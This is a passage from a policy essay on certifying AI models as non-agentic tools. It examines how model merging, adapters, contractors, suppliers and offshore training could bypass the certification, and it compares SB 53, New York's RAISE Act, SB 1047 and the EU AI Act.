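European law already has a similar mechanism. A provider whose model exceeds 1e25 FLOP of training compute can try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, or when it becomes known that they will. The same duty applies if the original information was substantially incomplete, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. A tool certificate could carry these conditions almost word for word.

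But the conditions would bind only the company that holds the certificate. A legislature would have to place a separate duty on anyone who trains the model further, and the authority would rarely learn about modified versions that were kept private.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical AI. A program that finds tumours in scans may improve with new data, but a full review of every update would be slow. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan.

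A plan for the fictional model might permit monthly news updates and preference optimization on single answers, but it would exclude any training in which the model acts through software. Before releasing an update, the developer would run a fixed set of agent tests in a strong scaffold and would need new approval if the score rose by more than 3 points.

The authority should always compare the updated model with the version it originally certified. Otherwise, five updates that each added 2 points would all pass, and the model would end up 10 points better at agent work. The authority would also have to replace the tests from time to time, since developers could start training for them.

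Plans of this kind require more work up front. The authority needs experts who can judge a proposed training method before anyone has used it, and the developer has to predict what it will want to change. Those changes are easier to predict for a medical device, which has a stated use, than for a general-purpose model whose developer may want to teach it almost anything. A plan would suit routine maintenance, but developers would still need a new review for a new training method. Like a declaration, a plan binds only the developer that agreed to it.

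### Once the weights are public

These remedies work best while the developer controls the weights. Once the weights are published, the developer can't recall them or learn of every modification. A legislature can still regulate companies that sell a modified model, because they have customers and contracts to lose. It could require each company to name the base model and declare its own agent training, regardless of how much computation that took compared with the original training. This would cover Cursor but not a group that uses its agent privately.

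Before certifying a model for open release, the authority could also train a copy as an agent, using about as much computation as a small company could afford, and test the result. OpenAI did something similar before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, when it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, partly with reinforcement learning. For general agent ability, a run like DeepSWE's would be a reasonable start. It took 9,216 chip-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

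The test is cheap enough to be practical for an authority, but many other people could also afford to do the same training. If the authority refused certificates to models that became capable agents after such a run, it would probably have to refuse most strong general-purpose models with public weights. Their developers could then offer them as tools only through their own servers or those of a licensed host.

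## Can an agent be assembled from separately trained parts?

A company can give the fictional model new abilities without training it, by attaching or adding weights trained elsewhere. This takes minutes, and a rule that applies only to training may not cover it. Agent skills survive this kind of assembly fairly well if at least one part had agent training. There is little evidence that parts without agent training combine into an agent.

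### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For each matrix $W$, the developer trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model then uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-16 adapter, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. Each has 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072, or about 0.8 percent as many as $W$. The product $BA$ is also 4,096 by 4,096, so the adapter can change every weight in $W$, but only in a restricted set of patterns.

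Adapters can hold nearly everything that full training teaches. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, used reinforcement learning to train specialists in five subjects, once by changing all the weights and once with rank-32 adapters. The two versions scored within 1.4 points of each other on every benchmark in their own subject. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use, rose from 63.9 to 72.2 with full agent training and to 72.3 with an adapter.

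Adapters also complicate certificates that cover exact weights. A company can load an adapter alongside the model without changing the original file, whose fingerprint still matches the certificate. It can also keep many adapters and choose one for each request. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) observes that practical systems accumulate many independently trained adapters, and that routing requests among them never produces a single combined model. A certificate for the original file would cover only one of the files in use.

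### Task vectors and merging

A task vector records how much fine-tuning changed each weight:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

To merge several specialists that started from the same base, a developer adds their task vectors to it, each multiplied by a chosen number:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2 + \dots$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in a coding specialist and 0.49 in a browsing specialist. The changes are +0.03 and −0.01. If both multipliers are 1, the merged weight is 0.52. If both are 0.5, it is 0.51, the plain average of the two specialists' weights. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out this equivalence.

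In this example the two changes partly cancel, which researchers call interference. Merging methods differ mainly in how they limit it. One popular method, TIES, drops the smallest changes. Where the specialists' changes move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the direction with the larger total change.

Task vectors can also transfer a skill to a third model. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) subtracts one model's weights from those of a twin trained with reinforcement learning on the same data, then adds the difference to another compatible model to improve its reasoning. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) explains part of why this can work, finding that the changes from reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal to those from ordinary fine-tuning, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. But *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*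 (2025) warns that conflicting changes can make the result worse, especially when the models' weights have drifted far apart.

### How much agent skill survives

Wu and colleagues merged their specialist models for mathematics, science, code, instruction following and agent work. The agent model was trained on about 10,000 simulated office tasks.

| Model | BFCL score, 4 billion parameters | BFCL score, 8 billion parameters |
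|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 58.6 |
| Agent specialist | 72.2 | 64.9 |
| All five merged, multipliers of 0.6 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| All five merged, plain average (multipliers of 0.2) | 65.9 | 60.5 |
| Mathematics specialist | 63.1 | 58.2 |
| Science specialist | 64.2 | 58.8 |
| Code specialist | 64.9 | 57.8 |
| Instruction-following specialist | 54.1 | 57.7 |

With multipliers of 0.6, the merged model kept 95 percent of the agent specialist's gain at the smaller size and 78 percent at the larger. The plain average kept only about a quarter. Retention varied by skill, with instruction following keeping roughly 60 percent of its gain on one benchmark.

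An agent's parts can come from people who never worked together. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026) merged three public agents that different groups had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each for coding, tool use and handling long documents. The coding agent's training had changed only 3.2 percent of the weights, while the other two had changed about half. Averaging three models divides any change that only one of them made by three, so the researchers averaged only the changes that agents shared and slightly enlarged those unique to one agent.

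The merged model averaged 66.6 across twelve tests, compared with 57.8 for the best single agent and 48.7 for the original model. It beat the tool agent 70.8 to 58.3 on one tool test, but that test has only 24 questions, so the gap is three questions. On a larger test, a simple merge scored 69.5, compared with 89.0 for the tool agent, and the improved method recovered the whole loss. These tool tests involve several calls in a single reply, so they are weak evidence about long agent tasks.

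McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used a more demanding test, AppWorld, in which a model completes tasks across several simulated apps. He trained one adapter on easy tasks, another on medium ones, and a third on both. Two merges of the first two adapters completed 14.3 and 15.5 percent of 168 new tasks, compared with 16.1 percent for the jointly trained model and 6.6 percent for the original model. The differences among the trained models were too small to distinguish from chance. Neither merge solved any of the 63 hardest tasks, so combining the two skills didn't produce a new one. McClendon trained each model only once and for about ten rounds, so a longer experiment might show a difference between merging and joint training.

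However, merging can extend an agent's skill to a new kind of input. In *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) merged Search-R1, the text-only search agent, with a vision model that had not learned to search but descended from the same Qwen model. Without further training, the merged model could look at a picture and decide to search for information about it. On MMSearch, a set of questions about images that require a search, it ran text searches for 79 percent of the questions. The vision model's accuracy was 8.8 percent without search. Prompting it to use search tools added less than 2 points, while merging added about 5, but the merged model didn't consistently beat a fixed program that searched every time.

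Other attempts at combining skills have gained little. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns written skill instructions into adapters. In a simulated household, the adapter for examining objects succeeded in 13 of 18 unfamiliar episodes. Directly adding a second adapter for picking things up lowered this to 11. Combining the two with a method that counted their shared components only once raised it to 14.

### Why developers train specialists separately

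Companies that build models this way usually have good engineering reasons. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that operates computers and phones through the screen. ByteDance ran reinforcement learning separately for web research, general website use and small browser games, starting each time from the same weights, and then combined the resulting models by weighted average. Joint training would have been unstable and too expensive because the tasks differ greatly in length and available actions. On tasks that needed several skills, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist for each skill.

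The practice extends beyond computer-use agents. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, as an average of separately trained specialists, though it notes that merged models can behave inconsistently and often need further training. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's internal assistant whose developers ran GRPO three times, for instruction following, function calling and general skills, and then merged the results. A short round of fine-tuning after the merge made the model slightly worse at instruction following and function calling, so the developers left it out, and the final step was the merge, an arithmetic operation.

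According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), developers of frontier models often train specialists and then combine them, but merging weights often gives disappointing results. Many use distillation instead. DeepSeek did so for V4, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that more than ten specialists each had their own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model then attempted tasks itself, and DeepSeek trained it to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would have assigned at each step. An authority shouldn't treat separate training as a sign of bad faith, but a declaration that described only V4's last stage would leave out most of its agent training.

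### A whole that nobody declares

Suppose three companies each start from the fictional model. One trains it to book rail tickets on a single website, another to sort email and the third to edit spreadsheets. Each company truthfully declares its training. Each result is a narrow agent, which a scheme like Aguirre's would permit under careful management. A fourth company then merges the three task vectors into the certified tool and sells the result as a general office assistant. It has done no training, so it can truthfully write "none" on its declaration.

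All four declarations may be correct, and they are complete under a rule that covers only a developer's own training, but none describes the model that customers use. Based on the evidence from Wu and McClendon, that model would probably be about as good at each task as the specialists. It might not handle work that none of the specialists had learned, and combining more parts would cause more interference, but a model with dozens of these skills could be hard to distinguish from a general agent.

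The wider wording proposed earlier would cover distillation like DeepSeek's when the tasks are agentic. It wouldn't cover the fourth company, because merging doesn't use any attempts at tasks.

Adding the word "merging" to the rule would help only partly, because *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialist models in a way that an engineer could reasonably call neither training nor merging. Each specialist answers a few hundred problems while software records the inputs to every layer. The software then solves a set of linear equations to get the weights for each layer of the combined model. Drafters can avoid a dispute over terms by covering "any process that produces new weights from existing ones, and any weights loaded together with the model". Routine conversions such as quantization would need an exemption.

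### Parts with no agent training

Wu and colleagues' table gives little support to another claim a developer might make, that its model became an agent only because several innocent parts were combined. The mathematics, science and code specialists scored within about a point of the original model on tool use, and the instruction-following specialist did worse. Every merge in the study included the agent specialist, so the experiment can't rule out that merging the other four would have improved tool use. If their separate effects added up, though, the total would be negative at both sizes.

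*Position* (a 2025 paper on reusing adapters, not the one on regulating agents) found that combining adapters doesn't help with new tasks unless the fine-tuning data already represented those tasks. Its evidence comes from theory and synthetic reasoning problems, so the finding may not fully apply to a large model with broad pretraining.

*RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence for the claim. It merged an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model in a way meant to preserve the markers that separate the model's thinking from its answer. The merged model followed instructions much better, reasoned about as well as before, and also improved in agent settings. The agent improvement is plausible because reasoning models often ignore the format they are given, and a tool request in the wrong format fails. DeepSeek's R1 had a similar weakness in function calling.

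But an improvement doesn't show that merging can create an agent, because today's instruction-tuned models have often had some training in tool use. A proper test would merge specialists with no agent training, built on a base model that also had none. For now, an authority that finds a capable agent assembled from supposedly non-agentic parts should first suspect that one of them had undeclared agent training. The combined model could still be a good starting point for later agent training, as Kimi-Dev's bug-fixing model was.

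### Declaring the system as served

The simplest remedy is to require a declaration from whoever offers the system to customers, covering everything that runs when a customer uses it. It would list each set of weights, with a fingerprint, and the models from which those weights descend. For a merged version of the fictional model, the list might look like this:

| Part | Maker | How it enters the system | Agent training |
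|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Original developer | Starting weights | None |
| Mathematics specialist | Original developer | Merged, multiplier 0.6 | None |
| Browsing specialist | Second company | Merged, multiplier 0.6 | Reinforcement learning, up to 30 turns |
| Email adapter | Third company | Loaded for requests about email | Imitation of 2,000 transcripts |
| Writing teacher | Unknown | Distilled into the base model | Unknown |

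The rule would then treat the system as agent-trained if any part was. An "unknown" would count as agent training unless the company could show there was none, since companies would otherwise have a reason not to ask. The drawback is that a few agent examples early in training would classify every model built on a popular one as agent-trained. DeepSeek put agent data into V4's mid-training, for instance, so no model built on V4 could qualify as a tool. A legislature that found this too strict could let the authority test such systems instead of refusing them automatically.

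Exempting parts with small multipliers would be a mistake. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, raising the multipliers from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the share of the agent gain that the smaller model kept from a quarter to nearly all. The right cutoff would depend on the other parts and on the method, so no fixed number would be reliable.

Testing the assembled system is harder when it has many adapters. If a company has ten and loads at most one at a time, the authority has eleven versions to test, including the model with no adapter. If the company can load any combination, there are 1,024. The certificate could limit which combinations the company may use, so that the authority needs to test only those.

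### How the European Union counts merged weights

The European Commission counts the computation behind merged or averaged weights toward a model's cumulative total, but its guidelines don't specify what to do when the merged models share a base. Suppose the developer gives four copies of the fictional model 5e22 FLOP of specialist training each and then merges them. If it counts the shared base once, the total is

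$$3\times10^{24} + 4 \times 5\times10^{22} = 3.2\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Adding the full training compute of all four specialists, including the shared pretraining each time, gives 4 × 3.05e24 = 1.22e25 FLOP, which is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Counting the pretraining once is more sensible, because the developer did it only once, but a legislature that copies the rule should state this explicitly.

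Distillation is treated differently from merging because the training of parent models doesn't count. For the smaller of Wu and colleagues' models, training the five specialists took 5,220 chip-hours, and merging them took almost none. Distilling them into one model took another 741. A provider that merged the specialists would count the 5,220 chip-hours in addition to the base model's training, while one that distilled them would add only about 741, even though the distilled model scored slightly higher on tool use.

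The total is also too coarse to reveal that one of the parts was an agent, which only a list of parts would show. The agent specialist took 700 hours on Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. Even at the chip's top speed, this is less than 4e20 FLOP, or about an eight-thousandth of the fictional model's training compute.

### When users combine public parts

A lineage list depends on someone having a duty to file it. If a user downloads the certified tool and a public agent adapter and runs them together at home, there may be no company to make the declaration. Most certification rules don't cover this, just as they don't cover private retraining, but it is much easier than retraining because the user needs no training data, environment or reward. A rank-16 adapter like McClendon's, for an 8-billion-parameter model, contains about 44 million weights and fits in a file of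 roughly 90 megabytes.

A legislature could require anyone who releases an agent adapter to name its base model and describe its training, and websites that host models could display this information. These labels would help companies avoid assembling an agent by mistake, but they would also make agent parts easier to find.

Before certifying a model with public weights, the authority could collect the strongest public agent adapters and task vectors for that model's family, add them to the model, and test the results. This should take far less computation than training a copy as an agent, because only the testing requires much. The result could become outdated as soon as somebody published a better adapter, so the authority would have to repeat the test.

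Models built on popular public bases are the most exposed, because most of these methods need parts that derive from the same base model. If a developer trains its own base model and has published no earlier version, few compatible parts will exist at release, but others can start making them once the weights are public.

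## Who declares training done by subsidiaries, contractors and vendors?

Developers buy much of what they need for agent training from other companies, and some pay another company to do the training. A declaration that covers only what the developer did can leave all of this out. Existing laws differ on whose training counts as the developer's, and the American ones don't require anyone to report how the model was trained.

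### What developers buy

The main product is an environment with graded tasks. A seller might build a working copy of a spreadsheet program, write several hundred tasks for it and supply a grader for each. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. Several said a task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and a few very complex software tasks cost $20,000. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures per quarter. An exclusive deal cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

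A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that counts more than 35 sellers of environments. OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. Copies of complicated products cost more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a program like Slack.

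The size of the market is unclear. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Mercor, one of the better-documented sellers, pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to write tasks and grade models' answers. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI as customers and puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $2 billion in June. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of another report in The Information, reports actual revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models. These figures cover all of Mercor's data and evaluation work, so only part of the money went to agent training.

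Other sellers are tiny. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, has nine employees. Its chief executive says in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) that four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers. The Paris company Ooak turns other companies' emails and project files into environments. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports that Ooak has about 30 employees and claims annualized revenue of more than $100 million. Ooak extrapolated that figure from two months of revenue, which would have been about $17 million.

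Ooak pays $50,000 to $1 million for a licence to a company's records. Its competitor micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on such records within a year (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). A record such as an inventory order becomes useful for training when other records show whether the goods arrived.

### Which purchases are training

Training changes a model's weights. Environments, tasks, graders and transcripts are inputs to training, and a customer can buy all of them without training anything. A customer can also use the same environment in several ways. Barber and Denain describe customers using environments for reinforcement learning, for testing models, and for producing successful transcripts for a model to imitate, sometimes in mid-training. An employee of one seller estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered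 requests for testing by 10 or 20 to 1.

The seller may not know whether a customer used its environments for reinforcement learning or for transcripts. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how much customers used them for transcripts, the founder thought that would be "pretty hard to answer". Developers also keep their plans from suppliers, because a request for a particular kind of data could show competitors what the developer is working on. Ooak's chief executive told Shao, "They share what we need to know."

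Some companies go further and help change the weights. *Together Post-Training* describes a service from the cloud company Together AI, much like Tinker, for supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on open models such as Qwen and Kimi. Applied Compute, a startup that trains custom models for businesses, has raised $350 million at a $3.25 billion valuation, according to Law360's *Latham-Led AI Startup Valued At $3.25B After Funding Round*.

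*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that Mercor would also help ordinary companies post-train open models. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) explains that Mercor first builds a custom test for each company, then starts post-training based on the results, partly in Deeptune's simulated applications. Neither makes clear whether Mercor or the customer would update the weights, which a training declaration would have to specify.

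| Purchase | Does the sale itself include training the customer's model? | What the customer should declare |
|---|---|---|
| Records of a company's work | No | Any environments or transcripts made from them |
| Environment or graded tasks | No | The seller, and whether the customer used them for training or only for testing |
| Agent transcripts | No | The seller, the model or people who produced them, and the stage that used them |
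| Hosted training | Yes, on the customer's instructions | The host, the method and the resulting weights |
| Training to order | Yes | The contractor, the method and the resulting weights |

Sellers sometimes also train models. Ooak trains small models on new records to see whether the models' scores improve before it recommends the records to a customer. This training belongs in the customer's declaration only if the customer's model descends from one of those small models or learns from its outputs.

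Buying inputs isn't training, but it can be good evidence of it. Commissioning the roughly 4,500 tasks used to train the coding agent DeepSWE would have cost between $900,000 and $9 million, at $200 to $2,000 each, compared with about $28,000 to rent the chips. An authority might notice a small agent-training project more easily from a developer's invoices than from its FLOP count. This method fails if the developer uses free public tasks or builds its own.

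### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. It doesn't cover the fictional model, which was trained with 3e24 FLOP. SB 53's definitions are still important because other legislatures copy them, as New York has done.

The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. The computation includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. The law defines an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another person. It uses the term only when adding up a corporate group's revenue to decide whether a developer is "large", and doesn't add up the group's training.

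Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5e25 FLOP and hires a contractor to give it 1e25 FLOP of agentic reinforcement learning. The total is

$$9.5\times10^{25} + 1\times10^{25} = 1.05\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is over the threshold, but the developer could argue that it didn't apply the last stage, and the contractor could argue that it used only 1e25 FLOP itself. A court might well reject both arguments, because a developer that orders training has arguably initiated it, and the total expressly includes the original run. A drafter could remove the doubt by adding "or has another person apply".

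Even a developer that SB 53 clearly covers wouldn't have to declare the agent training. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither list includes training stages or suppliers. Handing a model to a contractor for further development doesn't count as deployment, so that step alone doesn't require a report.

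The people most likely to know about training that a developer buys from another company may hesitate to report it. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The bill protects the developer's own employees only if their jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A tool-only rule should protect anyone who works on the model, whichever company pays them.

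From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It could recommend counting training by affiliates and contractors, but only the legislature can make that change.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally came closer to covering models trained on another model's outputs. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. This clause could have covered a model trained on a frontier model's agent transcripts, however little computation the developer itself used.

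The March 2026 amendments removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. They replaced it with California's definition, nearly word for word, so the uncertainty about what a developer "applies" now exists in both states. The change removed little practical coverage, because the original law's main duties applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Those thresholds would have excluded most small companies that train on bought transcripts.

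The same amendments deleted a section that protected whistleblowers, including those working for contractors and subcontractors, but added a requirement that large developers tell the state who owns them. A privately held developer must name everyone who holds 5 percent or more, or has done so in the past five years, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This information could help an official find a sister company with the same owner, but it doesn't include the owner's other companies or the developer's contractors.

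The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules for it, including rules on additional reporting. The office might ask who trained each model and at which stage, without needing new legislation.

### The European Union's definition of a provider

The European Union's AI Act assigns responsibility for outside work more clearly. A provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Later training on the provider's behalf also counts as part of the model, so a provider that hires a contractor to do agent training must include that training in its technical documentation, unless the exemption for open models applies.

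The definition works less well for a subsidiary that trains the model for its own business. If the subsidiary isn't acting for its parent, it is just another company modifying a model, and it would probably have nothing to document under the one-third test. The outcome depends on what "on behalf of" means, and two companies with the same owner can easily write their contracts to support either answer.

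### SB 1047 and corporate structure

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill's June 2024 version told courts to disregard the formal separation between affiliated companies under two conditions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). One condition was that the companies had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". The other was that the structure would prevent the state from collecting penalties or obtaining a court order. SB 53 appears to have no equivalent.

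A clause like this discourages companies from putting risky training in a subsidiary with no assets. But it determines who pays after a violation, not who files a declaration beforehand. It also requires proof of why the companies chose their structure, which is difficult because most large groups have subsidiaries for tax, employment or historical reasons. And it covers only affiliates, not independent contractors.

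SB 1047's definition of a developer was also weak because it covered the person who "performs" the initial training, including fine-tuning above 3e25 FLOP. Read literally, that person would be the contractor, even if another company ordered the work and would sell the model.

### Three versions of the fictional developer

In the first version, the developer sends its certified model to a wholly owned subsidiary, which trains it further with agentic reinforcement learning and sells it under another brand. The developer's declaration of "none" remains true, as in the earlier case of a sister company. The subsidiary couldn't truthfully declare "none" for its own training, but it might never file a declaration if the certificate stays attached to the model's name.

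In the second version, an independent contractor does the training and returns the new weights, which the developer releases. The developer's declaration of "none" is again literally true, and the people who signed it may not know what the contractor did.

In the third version, a vendor sells the same 5,000 agent transcripts to anyone who pays, and the developer trains its model to imitate them. The vendor never sees the model, and holding it responsible for every customer's training would be unreasonable. The developer trained the model itself, but by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the fictional rule still allows it to declare "none".

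The table shows what would happen if a tool-only rule copied the existing wording.

| Version | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | AI Act | SB 1047's clause on affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary trains the model | Unclear, because affiliates count only toward revenue | The developer's training if the subsidiary acts for it | Could make both companies liable if they chose the structure to avoid liability |
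| A contractor trains the model | Unclear, because the developer ordered the training but may not have "applied" it | The developer's training | Doesn't apply |
| The developer imitates a vendor's transcripts | The developer's training | The developer's training | Doesn't apply |

The transcript vendor raises another difficulty in Europe, where the computation total includes generating private synthetic data but not publicly accessible data. It isn't clear whether a dataset that anyone can buy is private or publicly accessible, or whether the buyer must count work the vendor finished before the two had any contact. The amount of computation hardly matters for a tool-only rule. The developer should report that it bought agent transcripts and name the model that produced them.

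### Counting affiliates and contractors

The least burdensome remedy is to attribute more training to the developer. A rule could state, "Training by an affiliate, or by anyone acting on the orders of the developer or an affiliate, counts as the developer's training." SB 53 already has a usable definition of an affiliate. The rule would add little work for small developers, because most have no affiliates and already know which contractors have worked on their weights.

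This sentence covers the subsidiary and the contractor. Covering the transcript vendor requires the wording proposed earlier, which includes records the developer bought to teach a model to act.

Control can be hard to establish, and it changes over time. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody personally invested in Deeptune a few months before Mercor bought it, and he told Lazarus that a possible acquisition was a main reason. A small personal stake probably wouldn't have made the two companies affiliates, but the purchase did. If a company like Deeptune trained a model shortly before being bought, it would count as independent under a test applied on the day of training. The rule should therefore also count past training by any company that is an affiliate on the day of filing.

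Some relationships would still escape the control test, such as a joint venture that neither partner controls. The earlier proposal, under which whoever offers the system to customers declares its whole lineage, would cover many of these cases. The developer would have to declare the contractor's work when it releases the weights, and the subsidiary would have to declare its own work when it sells the model. The control test would still be needed to stop a developer from keeping its certificate while a subsidiary sells the agent version.

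### Passing the duty down by contract

A developer can declare a contractor's training only if it knows the training took place. The rule could require every contract for post-training work to make the supplier disclose its methods and demand the same of its own subcontractors. The authority would then deal mainly with the developer, which profits from the certificate and would bear the cost first.

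The drawback is that the developer may prefer not to know, and a supplier that wants more work may give the answer its customer hopes for. SB 53 excuses certain false statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. If a tool-only rule copied that defence, it would probably excuse a developer that believed a contractor's false answer of "none". That seems fair only if the contractor is liable for the lie and the developer must show that it asked.

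Small companies would have trouble negotiating such terms. A startup that buys a few tasks from a supplier worth $20 billion can't dictate the contract, and Halluminate, which has nine employees, could receive a different questionnaire from each customer. The authority could prevent both problems by publishing one standard form. A seller would complete it once for each non-exclusive product and give the same copy to every buyer. Exclusive products would need a form for each contract, but their higher prices should easily cover the cost.

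### Declarations by suppliers

Suppliers could also report directly to the authority, giving it an independent check that neither a control test nor a contract provides. Suppose a vendor reports selling the fictional developer 2,000 graded office tasks in March, and the developer's declaration for that year lists no agent training. The developer may have used the tasks only for testing, but an official would have a reason to ask.

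A seller should report only what it can know, such as the customer, the product, the number of tasks and the date. If it had to certify how the customer used the product, it would be guessing. A company that updates a customer's weights knows much more and should report on the training itself, as proposed earlier for hosts.

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle. Ooak declined to name its customers because of its agreements with them, so a law requiring suppliers to report to the authority would have to override such agreements. The reports would also be valuable to thieves. In March 2026, hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor, including records of how Meta builds its reinforcement learning pipelines. An authority that collected similar details from every supplier would be an even better target. Suppliers could instead keep the detailed records and file only a short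 notice of each sale.

An exemption for small suppliers would be better based on sales to each customer, for example less than $100,000 a year, than on staff numbers or total revenue. That threshold would exempt someone who sells a single copy of a website for $20,000. A threshold based on staff numbers would exempt Halluminate, which reports annualized revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt both Halluminate and Ooak.

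But small sales can matter, as the roughly 100 transcripts in the Kimi-Dev experiment did. If a transcript costs about as much as a task, 100 would cost between $20,000 and $200,000, and many such sales would fall below the threshold. The exemption should therefore excuse the supplier only from giving notice. The developer would still have to list every purchase it used for agent training, and the supplier would still have to keep sales records and answer questions.

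A reasonable division of work would make the developer responsible for the whole declaration, require a separate filing from any company that changes the weights, and ask sellers of inputs for short notices of large sales. Suppliers in other countries may be harder to reach. Developers may also come to rely less on suppliers, since one founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing "substantially more in-housing". When a developer builds its own environments, no seller can report them, so the authority would have to rely on the developer's logs and staff.

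## Does it matter where each training stage is run?

The fictional developer could also do its agent training in another country. Whether it would have to declare this training depends on what brings a developer under the rule. A legislature can base the rule's reach on the place of training, the developer's home country, the chips or the market where the developer sells the model.

Suppose the developer has its headquarters in the country with the tool-only rule. It pretrains the model there, sends the weights to a data centre abroad for agentic reinforcement learning, and then brings them back to sell.

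| The rule applies to | Covers the agent training abroad? | Covers a foreign company's model sold in the country? | What else it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training done in the country | No | Only stages done there | Imported models in general |
| Developers based in the country | Yes | No | Foreign companies that the developer doesn't own, unless the rule names them |
| Training on certain chips | Yes, if it uses enough of them | Yes, on the same condition | Small stages, and training on other chips |
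| Models sold in the country | Yes | Yes | Models that the developer sells only abroad or keeps for its own use |

### Moving reinforcement learning abroad

Moving a whole training stage abroad takes little more than a copy of the weights and some chips. If the fictional model has 33 billion parameters at two bytes each, its weights fill 66 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about nine minutes. An agent-training project of DeepSWE's size then needs 64 H100 chips for six days.

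A developer can also move part of a stage to another site, which is easier in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that during pretraining, chips normally have to update each other several times a second, so distance slows them down. Reinforcement learning needs fewer of these exchanges. The machines that generate rollouts need a recent copy of the weights and send back mostly text.

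Suppose each update uses 512 rollouts of 50,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, they come to about 100 megabytes, which the same connection could carry in under a second. Sending out the new weights would take another nine minutes. That is tolerable for slow agent tasks, such as the web research tasks that took Zhou and colleagues 20 to 30 minutes per training step. Cursor has already divided its work with Fireworks this way, and sent only the changes to the weights.

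The advantage shrinks for larger models. Sending each copy of a trillion-parameter model over the same connection would take about four and a half hours, so the developer would have to pay for a faster connection or send only the changes. Machines that keep generating rollouts while they wait will use outdated weights, and training becomes less reliable if the weights are too old. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers understand reinforcement learning less well than pretraining and that its effect on decentralized training is highly uncertain.

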